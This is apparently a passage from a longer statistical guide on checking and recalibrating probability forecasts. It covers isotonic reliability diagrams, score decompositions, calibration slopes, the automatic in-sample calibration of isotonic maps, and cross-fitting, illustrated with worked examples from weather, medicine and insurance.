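### Rain in Niamey and the isotonic reliability diagram

Reliability diagrams have the same instability. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, illustrate it with next-day rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, covering the 92 days from July to September 2016. They drew the diagram for one set of forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three diagrams looked drastically different, and a sharp upward spike in one came from a sparsely filled bin. A reader could have judged the same forecasts differently depending on the number of bins.

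Even when every bin holds the same number of cases, a small change can move many cases into another bin at once if they all share a forecast value on a bin edge. This can happen in large data sets too.

The CORP approach (consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and PAV-based) uses isotonic regression to choose the bins of a reliability diagram. You run the PAV algorithm on the forecasts and outcomes, then plot each fitted value against its forecast and connect the points with straight lines. Each flat stretch is a bin, and its height is the outcome frequency in that bin. Nobody has to pick the number of bins or their edges, so two analysts with the same data will draw the same diagram.

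One of the Niamey forecasts, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), predicted rain too often. Its probability of rain is the share of an ensemble of 52 weather simulations that produce rain. PAV put the forecasts from 9/52 to 20/52 (about 17% to 38%) in one bin and those from 21/52 to 42/52 (about 40% to 81%) in another. It rained on 12.5% of the days in the first bin and 48.1% of the days in the second.

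When an isotonic fit is used to check calibration, it leaves the forecasts unchanged. The ensemble's 60% chance of rain stays at 60%, and the fit estimates how often it rained after similar forecasts. Recalibration instead replaces new forecasts with the fitted values.

An isotonic curve can't go down, which limits overfitting, whereas a fixed-bin diagram can zigzag when its bins hold few cases. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the isotonic curve came closer than fixed bins to the true frequencies in almost every setting. They argue that practitioners dismiss falling stretches as artefacts anyway. Dismissing them is usually reasonable, but a falling stretch can be real, as it was for the bank's fraud model, and the isotonic diagram would show it as flat.

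**Consistency bands.** Even a calibrated forecast's curve won't lie exactly on the diagonal after 92 days, and a consistency band shows how far it could stray by chance. To build one, Dimitriadis and colleagues assume that every forecast probability is right, simulate outcomes from those probabilities, and run PAV on the simulated outcomes. After many repetitions, the band at each forecast value is the range that contains the middle 90% of the simulated curves. The band lies around the diagonal, and a curve well outside it is evidence of miscalibration. They also offer confidence bands, which lie around the estimated curve. For these, they simulate outcomes from the isotonic fitted values instead of the original forecasts.

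Both kinds of band assume that the cases are independent, or at least that their order carries no information. Weather often breaks this assumption because wet days tend to follow wet days, so 92 consecutive days can contain much less information than 92 independent ones. To allow for this, *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) resamples blocks of consecutive forecasts 1,000 times to draw the confidence bands for its isotonic diagrams.

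### Splitting a score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

The isotonic fit also gives a way to separate miscalibration from poor discrimination in a single score. Compute three averages over the same cases, using the Brier score or any other proper scoring rule:

- S, the score of the original forecasts;
- S_C, the score of the PAV-fitted values;
- S_R, the score of a constant forecast equal to the overall outcome frequency.

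Then define miscalibration as S − S_C, discrimination as S_R − S_C and uncertainty as S_R. It follows at once that

S = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

When forecasts take only a few values and the outcome frequency never falls as the forecast rises, this decomposition is the same as the older one into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. If the forecasts are continuous and you have to bin them, the older components no longer add up exactly to the score. The new components always do, and Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative. Either can be negative if you replace PAV with another recalibration method.

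They applied it to four forecasts for Niamey: the ECMWF ensemble, a reference forecast based on past climate (EPC), a statistically corrected version of the ensemble (EMOS, the forecast with the three different diagrams), and a purely statistical forecast from data (Logistic). The last column is the score after subtracting miscalibration.

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Score of the PAV-fitted values |
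|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 | 0.200 |
| EPC | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 | 0.212 |
| EMOS | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 | 0.214 |
| Logistic | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 | 0.189 |

The ensemble, one of the world's leading weather systems, scored 0.266, which is its miscalibration (0.066) minus its discrimination (0.044) plus the uncertainty (0.244). This is worse than the 0.244 that a constant forecast at the overall frequency would have scored. The ensemble's discrimination was second best, and its main problem was miscalibration. EMOS, a statistical correction, removed about three quarters of the miscalibration, but the corrected forecasts discriminated less well than the ensemble. With only 92 days of data, I wouldn't read much into differences of 0.01.

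The miscalibration term also tends to be too high, because PAV picks the order-preserving correction that best fits the same outcomes used to score it. In the ten cases, the forecasts have a Brier score of 0.1625 and the PAV-fitted values score 0.1167, so the split attributes 0.046 to miscalibration. But if the forecasts were exactly the true probabilities, their expected Brier score would be 0.1675, slightly worse than the actual score, so the Brier score gives no evidence of miscalibration.

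Without the order condition, the bias would be much larger, because the fit would match every outcome and the whole 0.1625 would count as miscalibration. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) restricts the fit further, replacing the isotonic curve with a straight line. The line overfits less when the forecasts are already close to calibrated, but it misses nonlinear miscalibration.

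Although the split is biased, it can reveal a loss of discrimination that the ECE misses. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined an experiment in which Gupta and Ramdas compared recalibration methods for image classifiers by calibration error alone. The best method by that measure was a form of histogram binning that corrects the probability of each category separately and doesn't rescale the results to add up to 1. Resin confirmed that it had the lowest miscalibration, but it achieved this by discarding discrimination. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it more than doubled the Brier score and raised the share of misclassified images from 4.9% to 11%. On the harder CIFAR-100, with a hundred categories, the share rose from 22.5% to 51.7%.

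### The calibration slope

Medical researchers often summarise calibration with a regression. Write the log-odds of a forecast f as ln(f / (1 − f)), and fit

log-odds of the event = α + β × log-odds of the forecast.

β is the calibration slope, and it is 1 for calibrated forecasts. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too timid. The calibration intercept is the value of α when you hold β at 1, as *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* sets out. It is 0 exactly when the forecasts are calibrated in the large. This is the curve that Platt scaling fits when you apply it to log-odds, but here it serves only as a measurement.

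Dora passed calibration-in-the-large and has an intercept of 0, but her slope of 0.54 correctly shows that her forecasts are too extreme. Van Calster and colleagues describe a case from 2019 in which both the intercept and the slope were far from ideal. A model of coronary artery disease, developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Correcting for the intercept alone would lower a forecast of 50% to 26%.

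The slope measures only the spread of the forecasts, so it can be close to 1 when they are badly wrong. Clara's forecasts are 20 or 30 percentage points too high, and her errors are larger than Dora's, but her slope of 0.85 is much closer to 1. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 in the test where it predicted 81 too few cancers. Even so, Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, found that 17 of 33 validation papers from 2017 and 2018 used the slope as their only measure of calibration.

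A model can be miscalibrated even when its calibration intercept and slope are both ideal. Suppose it forecasts 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% for four groups of equal size, and the event happens in 30%, 30%, 50% and 90% of them. Every forecast is off by ten percentage points, yet the intercept is exactly 0 and the slope is 1, because the errors sum to zero both unweighted and weighted by the log-odds of the forecasts. An isotonic diagram with enough data would show all four errors.

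### Auto-calibration

All these checks approximate a condition called auto-calibration, which holds when the outcomes among cases with a given forecast follow that forecast. For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as calibration. Calibration-in-the-large is strictly weaker, as Resin and colleagues show with a forecast built from random past data. In the town, that would mean picking ten past days at random each morning and forecasting the share that were wet. The average forecast would be 30%, as it should be, but it would rain on 30% of days whether the forecast was 10% or 50%.

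The idea extends to amounts, where a forecast f of the mean should satisfy E(Y | f) = f, a property called auto-calibration. Wüthrich (2026) explains in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* that, for an insurer, calibration-in-the-large ensures that premiums cover claims in total. Auto-calibration also ensures that each price group covers its own claims, so customers at one price don't subsidise customers at another.

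Without the insurers' weighting by length of cover, the average loss can be misleading. Suppose one car policy runs for a year without a claim, and another ends after three months, when the owner replaces the car after an accident that costs the insurer $1,000. The losses per year of cover are $0 and $4,000, which average $2,000 if the two policies count equally. An insurer that charged $2,000 a year would collect $2,500 for the 1.25 years of cover and pay out $1,000. Weighted by time, the average is $800 a year, and an insurer that charged this would collect exactly $1,000.

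Gneiting and Resin (2023), in *Regression diagnostics meets forecast evaluation*, extend the isotonic diagram and the score split to such amounts. They found that two models of butterfly populations were both reliable, but one discriminated considerably better. They also warn that auto-calibration doesn't guarantee calibration of every summary of a forecast. For example, suppose each day's temperature is correctly forecast with a spread of one degree around a different centre. Grouping the days by forecast spread puts them all in one group, whose temperatures vary by much more than a degree.

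Auto-calibration doesn't make each individual forecast right, since the days when Ben says 60% may have different probabilities that he could distinguish with a barometer. Van Calster and colleagues use the term strong calibration for forecasts that are right for every combination of the model's inputs, and in 2019 they called it a utopian goal. Researchers can partly check for it by drawing separate diagrams for subgroups, such as women before and after menopause for ADNEX.

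### Choosing a check

| What you want to know | Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Are the forecasts too high or too low overall? | Calibration-in-the-large, calibration intercept | Errors in opposite directions |
| Are they too extreme or too timid? | Calibration slope | A wrong overall level, errors that bend both ways |
| Where on the scale are they wrong? | Isotonic reliability diagram with bands | Stretches where the true frequency falls |
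| How much of the score is due to miscalibration? | Miscalibration term of the score split | It is too high in small samples |
| How well do they separate cases? | Discrimination term, area under the ROC curve | Miscalibration |
| Which of two forecasts is more accurate? | Brier score or log loss | The reason for the difference |

The choice of check depends partly on the amount of data. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve, and accept the intercept and slope alone for smaller data sets. They advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a once-standard significance test that groups patients by risk. Its p-value depends on the grouping and doesn't show the direction or size of the error. The test can easily miss serious miscalibration in a small study and find a trivial amount significant in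 a very large one.

Classification accuracy is also a poor way to judge recalibration. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX with a logistic curve in 2024, the Brier score and log loss improved, but accuracy at the recommended 10% cut-off got worse. Recalibration raised the predicted probabilities and so moved more women above the cut-off, including women with benign tumours. Accuracy gives equal weight to an unnecessary operation and a missed cancer, whereas a 10% cut-off implies that a missed cancer is nine times worse.

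The score split is the most directly useful of these checks for deciding whether to recalibrate. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared solar flare forecasts, including one from the Korean Space Weather Agency, with a Brier score of 0.184, and one from Trinity College Dublin, with 0.193. The Korean forecast was better as issued, but its miscalibration was only 0.007, against 0.034 for the Dublin forecast. With PAV-fitted values, the Korean forecast scored 0.177 and the Dublin forecast 0.159. The Dublin forecast therefore has more to gain from recalibration and might overtake the Korean one. Testing this requires fitting the map on one set of days and scoring it on another, because an isotonic map passes all of these calibration checks on the data it was fitted to.

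## Why agreement on the fitting data is automatic

An isotonic map would pass the usual calibration checks on the cases used to fit it even if the outcomes were coin tosses.

### The proof

If a block has k cases and m of them are positive, PAV gives each case the average, m/k, and the k predictions add up to

k × (m/k) = m,

which is the number of events in the block. Adding up the blocks, the predictions for the whole calibration set add up to the total number of events. So the average prediction equals the event frequency in every block and overall. In the ten-case example the predictions add up to 2 × 0 + 3 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/2 + 3 × 1 = 5, and five of the ten cases are positive. Wüthrich and Ziegel give the same proof with weights, where weighted sums replace the counts.

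The proof makes no assumption about where the outcomes came from. Suppose you replace the ten outcomes with coin tosses and get 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. PAV gives 1/3 to the first three cases, 1/2 to the next six and 1 to the last. These predictions also add up to 5, the number of heads. The map now assigns a probability of 100% to a score of 0.95 because one coin landed heads.

If we merge blocks with equal values, the cases with prediction v are exactly the cases in one block, and the event happened in a fraction v of them. The reliability diagram on the fitting data therefore lies on the diagonal. The ECE is 0 for any bins that keep equal predictions together, because each bin then consists of whole blocks. The miscalibration term of the score decomposition is also 0, because running PAV on its own output changes nothing.

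van der Laan and van der Laan prove a more general version. Let gᵢ be the fitted value for case i and h any function at all. Then

h(g₁)(y₁ − g₁) + … + h(gₙ)(yₙ − gₙ) = 0,

because h(g) is constant within a block and the errors y − g in each block add up to zero. If h is the log-odds, this is the condition for a calibration slope of 1, so the slope check also succeeds automatically (leaving aside fitted values of 0 and 1, whose log-odds are infinite). The equation also implies that no further correction of the fitted values can lower their squared error on the calibration set.

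Other methods besides isotonic regression are also automatically calibrated on their fitting data. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, prove that a method that sorts cases into bins and gives each bin its own value is calibrated on the fitting data exactly when each value is the bin's average outcome. A regression tree meets this condition, and so does a lookup table that stores the outcome of every case, even though the table is useless for new cases.

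The Brier score on the calibration set can't get worse either, because leaving the scores unchanged is a non-decreasing map and PAV picks the best of all such maps. Wüthrich and Ziegel report an example in which a neural network predicted the size of 683 Swedish motorcycle insurance claims from the motorcycle's age and risk class. Its predictions averaged 24,932 kronor, while the claims averaged 24,641. After isotonic recalibration, the average prediction was exactly 24,641, and the typical error (root mean squared error) fell from 32,562 to 32,005. Both results were to be expected whether or not the correction would help with future claims. Wüthrich and Ziegel judged 683 claims too few for a reasonable test on separate data.

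### Ten cases whose scores were already right

Suppose the raw scores in the ten-case example are the true probabilities. Any change to them then makes the forecasts for new cases worse. In the table, p is the true probability, y is the outcome and g is the fitted value.

| Case | p | y | g | (y − p)² | (y − g)² | p(1 − p) | (g − p)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
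| 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.1275 | 0.0225 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.5625 | 0.4444 | 0.1875 | 0.0069 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.1225 | 0.1111 | 0.2275 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.2025 | 0.1111 | 0.2475 | 0.0136 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.2025 | 0.2500 | 0.2475 | 0.0025 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.4225 | 0.2500 | 0.2275 | 0.0225 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.1275 | 0.0225 |
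| 10 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| Average | | | | 0.1625 | 0.1167 | 0.1675 | 0.0158 |

On the calibration set, recalibration appears to improve the forecasts, lowering the Brier score from 0.1625 to 0.1167. On ten new outcomes drawn from the same true probabilities, the raw scores have an expected Brier score of 0.1675, all of it noise. The recalibrated forecasts have the same noise plus their mean squared distance from the true probabilities, for an expected score of 0.1675 + 0.0158 = 0.1833. Recalibration therefore worsens the expected score on new outcomes by about 0.016, despite the apparent gain of 0.046 on the calibration set.

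When the raw scores are the true probabilities, the apparent gain is always at least as large as the real loss. To see why, write y − p as (y − g) + (g − p), square it and add up the cases. The terms in (y − g)g add up to zero by the equation above, which leaves

sum of (y − p)² − sum of (y − g)² = sum of (g − p)² − 2 × sum of (y − g)p.

The left side is the apparent gain, and the first term on the right is the real loss. The last sum is never positive. Within a block, positive errors y − g tend to come before negative ones, which is why PAV merged those cases. Since p rises along the block, the negative errors get the larger weights. For the ten cases, dividing by ten gives 0.0458 = 0.0158 + 0.0300.

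If the raw scores had been wrong, part of the gain would have been real, but we couldn't tell how much from the fall in the Brier score on the calibration set.

### Scores that carry no information

Now suppose that the scores are worthless. Every one of n cases has the same true probability p, whatever its score, as if you had sorted a pile of coin tosses by a random number. The best forecast is p for every case. The sum of (y − g)p is then p times the sum of the errors, which is zero, so the extra term disappears:

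apparent gain over forecasting p = real loss on new outcomes at the same scores.

This holds for every set of outcomes, so it also holds on average. The average size is known exactly. Soloff, Guntuboyina and Pitman (2018), in *Distribution-free properties of isotonic regression*, prove that the expected value of both sides, per case, is

p(1 − p)H/n, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

This proof of the exact formula covers any independent and identically distributed noise, including when outcomes are 0 or 1. Earlier proofs covered only normally distributed noise.

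The proof compares the fitted values with the running averages of the outcomes, which are much simpler. The first running average is y₁, the second is the average of y₁ and y₂, and the last is the average of all n outcomes. Soloff and colleagues show that the lowest fitted value has the same distribution as the lowest running average, the second lowest fitted value has the same distribution as the second lowest running average, and so on. You can check this for two tosses of a fair coin, which have four equally likely results.

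| Outcomes | Fitted values | Running averages | Sum of (g − 1/2)² | Same sum for the running averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two methods give different numbers for the same tosses, but across the four rows the lower fitted value and the lower running average are both 0, 0, 1/2 and 1, so each averages 0.375. The higher values also match, but in a different order.

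For longer sequences, we can subtract any level t from each outcome and keep a running total from the lowest score to the highest. The number of fitted values at or below t equals the position at which the total last reaches its minimum. The number of running averages at or below t equals the number of positions at which the total is zero or negative. Sparre Andersen proved that these two counts have the same distribution when the order of the outcomes carries no information. This holds for every t, so the sorted fitted values and the sorted running averages match in distribution.

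An average of k outcomes has variance p(1 − p)/k. Adding these variances for k = 1 to n gives p(1 − p)H, and dividing by n gives the formula. For two coin tosses, the total is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, as in the table.

For p = 0.5, a forecast of 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25, and the isotonic fit does as follows.

| Cases (n) | H | Apparent gain and real loss | Brier score on the fitting data | Brier score on new outcomes |
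|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | 0.073 | 0.177 | 0.323 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 0.013 | 0.237 | 0.263 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 0.0019 | 0.2481 | 0.2519 |
| 10,000 | 9.79 | 0.0002 | 0.2498 | 0.2502 |

With 100 coin tosses, forecasting their overall frequency raises the expected squared error on new tosses by p(1 − p)/n = 0.0025, compared with forecasting the true probability p. Copying each outcome as the forecast for its position raises it by p(1 − p) = 0.25. The isotonic fit raises it by 0.013, so it overfits about five times as much as the overall frequency and far less than copying the outcomes.

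The fit is restrained because it uses few blocks. When the true probability is constant, the expected number of blocks grows only like log n, so going from 100 cases to 1,000 adds only about two. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to Sparre Andersen in 1954. Some of the blocks are very large, so their averages come close to the overall frequency, as Guntuboyina and Sen (2017) explain in their review of the theory, *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression*. Even so, a map fitted to coin tosses usually has several rising steps and looks like weak evidence that the scores work.

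Rossellini and colleagues also show that 0-or-1 outcomes can produce at most about 0.88 × n^(2/3) blocks, or roughly 88 for 1,000 cases, however informative the scores are. Only a few blocks can be small, because every block needs a different average and small blocks have few possible averages. For example, a block that averages 3/7 must contain at least seven cases.

### Overfitting at the two ends

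The small blocks tend to sit at the ends of the map, because the lowest- and highest-scoring cases have neighbours to merge with on one side only. If the lowest-scoring case has outcome 0, no block lies below it to force a merge, and the map starts at 0. Wüthrich notes that if an insurer's lowest-premium customer also has the smallest claim, the customer's fitted value is that claim, with no averaging. When Wüthrich and Ziegel gave their motorcycle model all six available inputs, the highest of its 23 fitted values came from a single observation.

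In the ten-case example, the five cases in the two end blocks account for 0.1125 of the 0.1583 total in the last column of the table, or 71% of the real loss.

More data doesn't remove the problem. If the scores are uninformative, each case is positive with probability p, whatever its score. The map starts at 0 if the lowest-scoring case is negative and ends at 1 if the highest-scoring case is positive. It avoids both extremes only if the lowest is positive and the highest is negative, which has probability p(1 − p), at most 1/4. So at least three times in four, the map contains a forecast of 0% or 100%, whether it was fitted to a hundred cases or a million. Statisticians call this "spiking". According to *Bayesian non-parametric ordinal regression under a monotonicity constraint* (2020), the name comes from Wu and colleagues, who in 2015 proposed a penalty to counter it.

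Few cases are involved. With p = 0.5, the run of negatives at the bottom averages one case, so its effect on the Brier score shrinks as n grows, although the log loss can still be infinite.

If the outcomes are coin tosses, the calibration set starts with exactly j negatives with probability (1/2)^(j+1), and new outcomes at those j positions are all negative with probability (1/2)^j. Multiplying these and summing over j gives 2/3, the chance that the bottom end causes no infinite loss. The top end has the same chance, so the chance that neither end causes one is 4/9. For any large n, the log loss on a full set of new outcomes is therefore infinite 56% of the time. In the ten-case example, where the scores are informative, the figure is 51%.

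Besides limiting the range of the forecasts, as described earlier, you can merge the end blocks with their neighbours.

Berta and colleagues emphasise that the order rule protects against overfitting. They trained a classifier on two types of forest cover, then recalibrated it with an isotonic fit built up one split at a time and with a similar method that ignored order. As the second method added bins, it began to overfit, and its log loss on test data rose. The isotonic method stopped splitting at about the point where its test loss was lowest. This agrees with the coin-toss comparison, in which the isotonic fit had a much lower loss than memorising did. But Berta and colleagues pulled each bin's average slightly away from 0 and 1 to prevent infinite losses, so their experiment doesn't show how an unmodified map behaves at the ends.

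### Outcomes the model has already seen

So far the calibration set has been separate from the model's training data. If you reuse the training cases for calibration, the scores themselves are misleading.

The boosted model mentioned earlier is the extreme case, since it scores every negative training case below every positive one. PAV finds no pair out of order, so the fitted map jumps from 0 to 1 between the highest-scoring negative and the lowest-scoring positive. The Brier score, log loss and ECE on the training cases are all exactly 0.

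On new cases, the map's Brier score is the share of cases that fall on the wrong side of the jump. If that share is 10%, the Brier score is 0.10 and the log loss is infinite. The map also gives the same prediction to a new case just above the jump as to one with the highest score.

The same error is milder when the model overfits less. Suppose that 99% of the training cases scored near 0.9 were positive, because the model had partly learned their outcomes, but only 80% of new cases with that score are. The map then sends 0.9 to 0.99 instead of 0.8, which makes an overconfident model more overconfident. scikit-learn's guide warns of this bias towards 0 and 1.

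How much this matters depends on the model. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested logistic correction, a formula that converts a booster's score directly into a probability without held-out cases. Over eight problems, it cut the average log loss on test data by 23% for boosted stumps, trees with a single split that are usually too simple to separate the training cases. It raised log loss by 16% for full trees, which often separate those cases completely. Logistic correction isn't isotonic regression, but it fails for the same reason, because the scores on the training cases no longer reflect any uncertainty.

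Wüthrich and Ziegel used the same claims to train their network and to fit the map, and they stopped the training early to limit overfitting. They cite work by Henzi and colleagues on a related method for predicting whole distributions, in which splitting the sample made no relevant difference to predictive performance. The theory there assumes that the ranking is easy to estimate, as it is for a model with a few parameters, so it gives little reason to expect the same for a large boosted model.

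### Held-out and cross-fitted data

A recalibrated model should be judged only on cases used neither to train the model nor to fit the map. With plenty of data, you can split it into three parts, train the model on the first, fit the map on the second, and compare the scores of the raw and recalibrated forecasts on the third.

With less data you can use cross-fitting. For a model that is already trained on other data, it works like this:

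1. Divide the calibration cases at random into, say, five folds.
2. Fit the isotonic map on four of the folds.
3. Apply it to the fifth fold and store the predictions.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the one left out.
5. Compute the Brier score or another check on all the stored predictions.

Each case contributes to four of the five maps, but its own prediction comes from the one map that didn't use it.

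Cross-validation gives each case a score from a model that didn't train on it. Fitting one isotonic map to the pooled scores protects the map from the model's overfitting. But as van der Laan and van der Laan point out, the pooled fit still uses every outcome, so its predictions for those cases match the outcomes by construction. A fair evaluation on each fold requires leaving that fold out of training, any tuning and the isotonic fit.

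Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, show how much the two kinds of check can differ. They studied Laya, a model that reads a text, chooses an answer from a list of options and reports its confidence. They used 1,065 questions that a language model had written and labelled. They sorted the questions into four groups by type and number of options, fitted a separate map for each group, and averaged the four ECEs.

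| Method | ECE on the fitting data | ECE with five-fold cross-fitting | Average over ten random divisions into folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.143 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.074 |
| Histogram binning | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.076 |
| Platt scaling | 0.035 | 0.078 | 0.046 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.078 |

Two methods have an error of 0.000 on the fitting data because they assign each bin its average outcome. Temperature scaling, with one parameter per group, has almost the same error on fitted and held-out cases. Isotonic regression helped on held-out questions, but much less than its in-sample result suggests. It also lowered the Brier score on those questions from 0.184 to 0.173.

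The table also shows that one random division into folds can mislead. The isotonic result of 0.108 is far above the average of 0.074, even though the standard deviation across the ten divisions was only 0.007. One group had just 25 questions, and each division changes which of them are in the same fold. Khan and Misri's simulations show that even perfectly calibrated forecasts can have an ECE of nearly 0.2 by chance in a group that small. An isotonic fit takes a fraction of a second, so it is easy to repeat the division several times and average the results.

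Cross-fitting usually beats a single split when labelled cases are scarce. *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) compares these options for a method that corrects a model in two stages, starting with a flexible tree-based correction. With 200 labelled cases, using the same cases for both stages gave an ECE of 0.33. Giving half of the cases to each stage lowered it to 0.096, and five-fold cross-fitting lowered it to 0.076. Log loss fell from 1.39 to 0.62 with the split and 0.60 with cross-fitting. Most of the improvement came from ending the reuse, and cross-fitting added a little more because every case could contribute to both stages.

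Random folds put similar cases on both sides of each split, so they test the map only on more data of the same kind. Khan and Misri, whose questions came from seven separate sets, tested temperature scaling by leaving out one whole set at a time. The average ECE was 0.099, compared with 0.073 for random folds and 0.143 without recalibration. Recalibration made the ECE worse on two of the seven sets. Leaving out whole years or whole hospitals is a better test for a map you plan to use on next year's patients or at a different hospital.

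## What can be proved about new cases

An isotonic map removes a model's miscalibration but adds error of its own because it is estimated from a limited number of outcomes. Several theorems bound that error on new cases. They rest on different assumptions, and some guarantee much less than they seem to.

### The condition for improvement

For a raw score s, let c(s) be the true frequency of the event among all cases with that score, and let g(s) be the recalibrated value. The algebra that split the Brier score into noise and squared distance also works with c(s) in place of the true probability. For new cases it gives:

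- raw scores: expected Brier score = average of c(s)(1 − c(s)) + average of (s − c(s))²
- recalibrated scores: expected Brier score = average of c(s)(1 − c(s)) + average of (g(s) − c(s))²

The first term is the same in both, so recalibration lowers the expected Brier score exactly when

average of (g(s) − c(s))² < average of (s − c(s))².

The right side is the model's miscalibration, and the left side is the error of the estimated curve.

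Clara forecasts 90% on days when it rains 60% of the time and 30% on days when it rains 10% of the time, so her miscalibration, the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, is 0.06. Suppose you estimate both frequencies from 100 past days, 40 of the first kind and 60 of the second. The estimates have variances of 0.24/40 and 0.09/60, which gives an average squared error of 0.0033. This is much smaller than 0.06, so recalibration improves her forecasts. Emil sorts the days in the same way but forecasts 62% and 11%. His miscalibration is only 0.0002, so a correction based on 100 days would make his forecasts worse on average. He would need about 1,500 days of records for the correction to do no harm on average.

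The curve's error has two parts, which Sun, Song and Hero, in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, separate as follows:

- The calibration part is the squared gap between each recalibrated value and the true frequency among all the cases that receive it.
- The sharpness part is the discrimination lost when cases with different true frequencies receive the same value.

In the ten-case example, the map gave 1/3 to three cases. If their true probabilities were 25%, 35% and 45%, their average would be 35%. The calibration part of the error, which comes from getting this average wrong, would be (1/3 − 0.35)² = 0.0003. The sharpness part, which comes from merging the cases, would be the variance of the three probabilities, 0.0067. Merging would therefore cause nearly all of the error in this block.

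Holding back data for calibration has a further cost, because the model then trains on less. This can weaken its discrimination, which no order-preserving map can restore. To include this cost, define a model's distortion as the average variance of the true probability among cases with the same score. A model's mean squared distance from the true probabilities is its miscalibration plus its distortion, as van der Laan, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects*, show for models that predict how much a treatment will help each patient. Recalibration on held-back data then pays off only if

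error of the curve + increase in distortion from training on less data < miscalibration of the model trained on all the data.

Suppose you have 2,000 labelled cases, and a model trained on all of them has a miscalibration of 0.004. If you hold back 1,000 to fit the curve, the curve's error might be 0.0025 and the distortion might rise by 0.002. The total of 0.0045 is more than 0.004, so you would do better to train on all the cases without recalibrating.

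van der Laan and colleagues avoid most of this cost with a method they call cross-calibration. It fits one isotonic map to pooled cross-validation scores and keeps all the models, say five, for use on new cases. A new case gets a score from each of the five models, the map recalibrates all five, and the median is the prediction. They prove that the median of five calibrated predictors has a squared calibration error of at most five times the sum of the five separate errors. An average has no such guarantee, and averaging calibrated predictions can leave them miscalibrated. In their simulations, cross-calibration gave substantially lower errors than a held-out calibration set.

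### How fast the curve's error shrinks

In Clara's and Emil's case, the average squared error of the two estimated frequencies is 0.33/n for n days of records. The squared error also falls as 1/n for any model whose scores take only a few distinct values, because the number of cases at each value grows in proportion to n. Dimitriadis and colleagues derive this rate for the isotonic fit from older results, assuming independent cases and a true curve c that never decreases.

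When nearly every case has a different score, you have to pool neighbouring cases to estimate the true frequencies, and the error falls more slowly. The simplest version to analyse uses B bins with equal numbers of cases. Suppose the true frequencies are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

- Each bin has n/B cases, so its average outcome has variance c(1 − c)B/n. Since c(1 − c) averages 1/6, the calibration part is about B/(6n).
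- The true frequencies within a bin span a range of 1/B, and the variance of an even spread over that range is 1/(12B²). This is the sharpness part.

More bins raise the first part and lower the second. Their sum is smallest when B = n^(1/3), where it equals n^(−2/3)/4. With 1,000 cases, the best number of bins is ten, and the curve's error is 0.0025.

Sun and colleagues prove the same rate more generally. Apart from logarithmic factors, they bound the error of equal-count binning with B bins and n cases by a multiple of B/n + 1/B², so the best number of bins grows as n^(1/3) and the error falls as n^(−2/3). They assume that the scores are continuous and the true curve never decreases. They also assume that between any two scores the curve rises by at most a fixed multiple of the share of cases between them, which rules out jumps. In their simulations, the calibration part of the error fell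 as n^(−0.99) and the sharpness part as B^(−1.83), close to the predicted powers of −1 and −2.

The error of the isotonic fit also falls as n^(−2/3), without requiring a choice of B. The usual proof assumes independent cases and a true curve with a strictly positive slope. If the true curve is flat, the second assumption fails, but the error is even smaller, of order (log n)/n, as the coin-toss calculation showed. A fixed number of bins gives a larger error once n is large enough. With ten bins, the sharpness part in the example stays at 0.0008 however much data you collect, which is a typical error of three percentage points.

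You can find how many cases you need before recalibration improves predictions by setting the curve's error equal to the miscalibration. The table uses the best number of bins and true frequencies spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Typical gap between raw score and true frequency | Miscalibration | Cases needed to break even | Best number of bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 0.01 | 125 | 5 |
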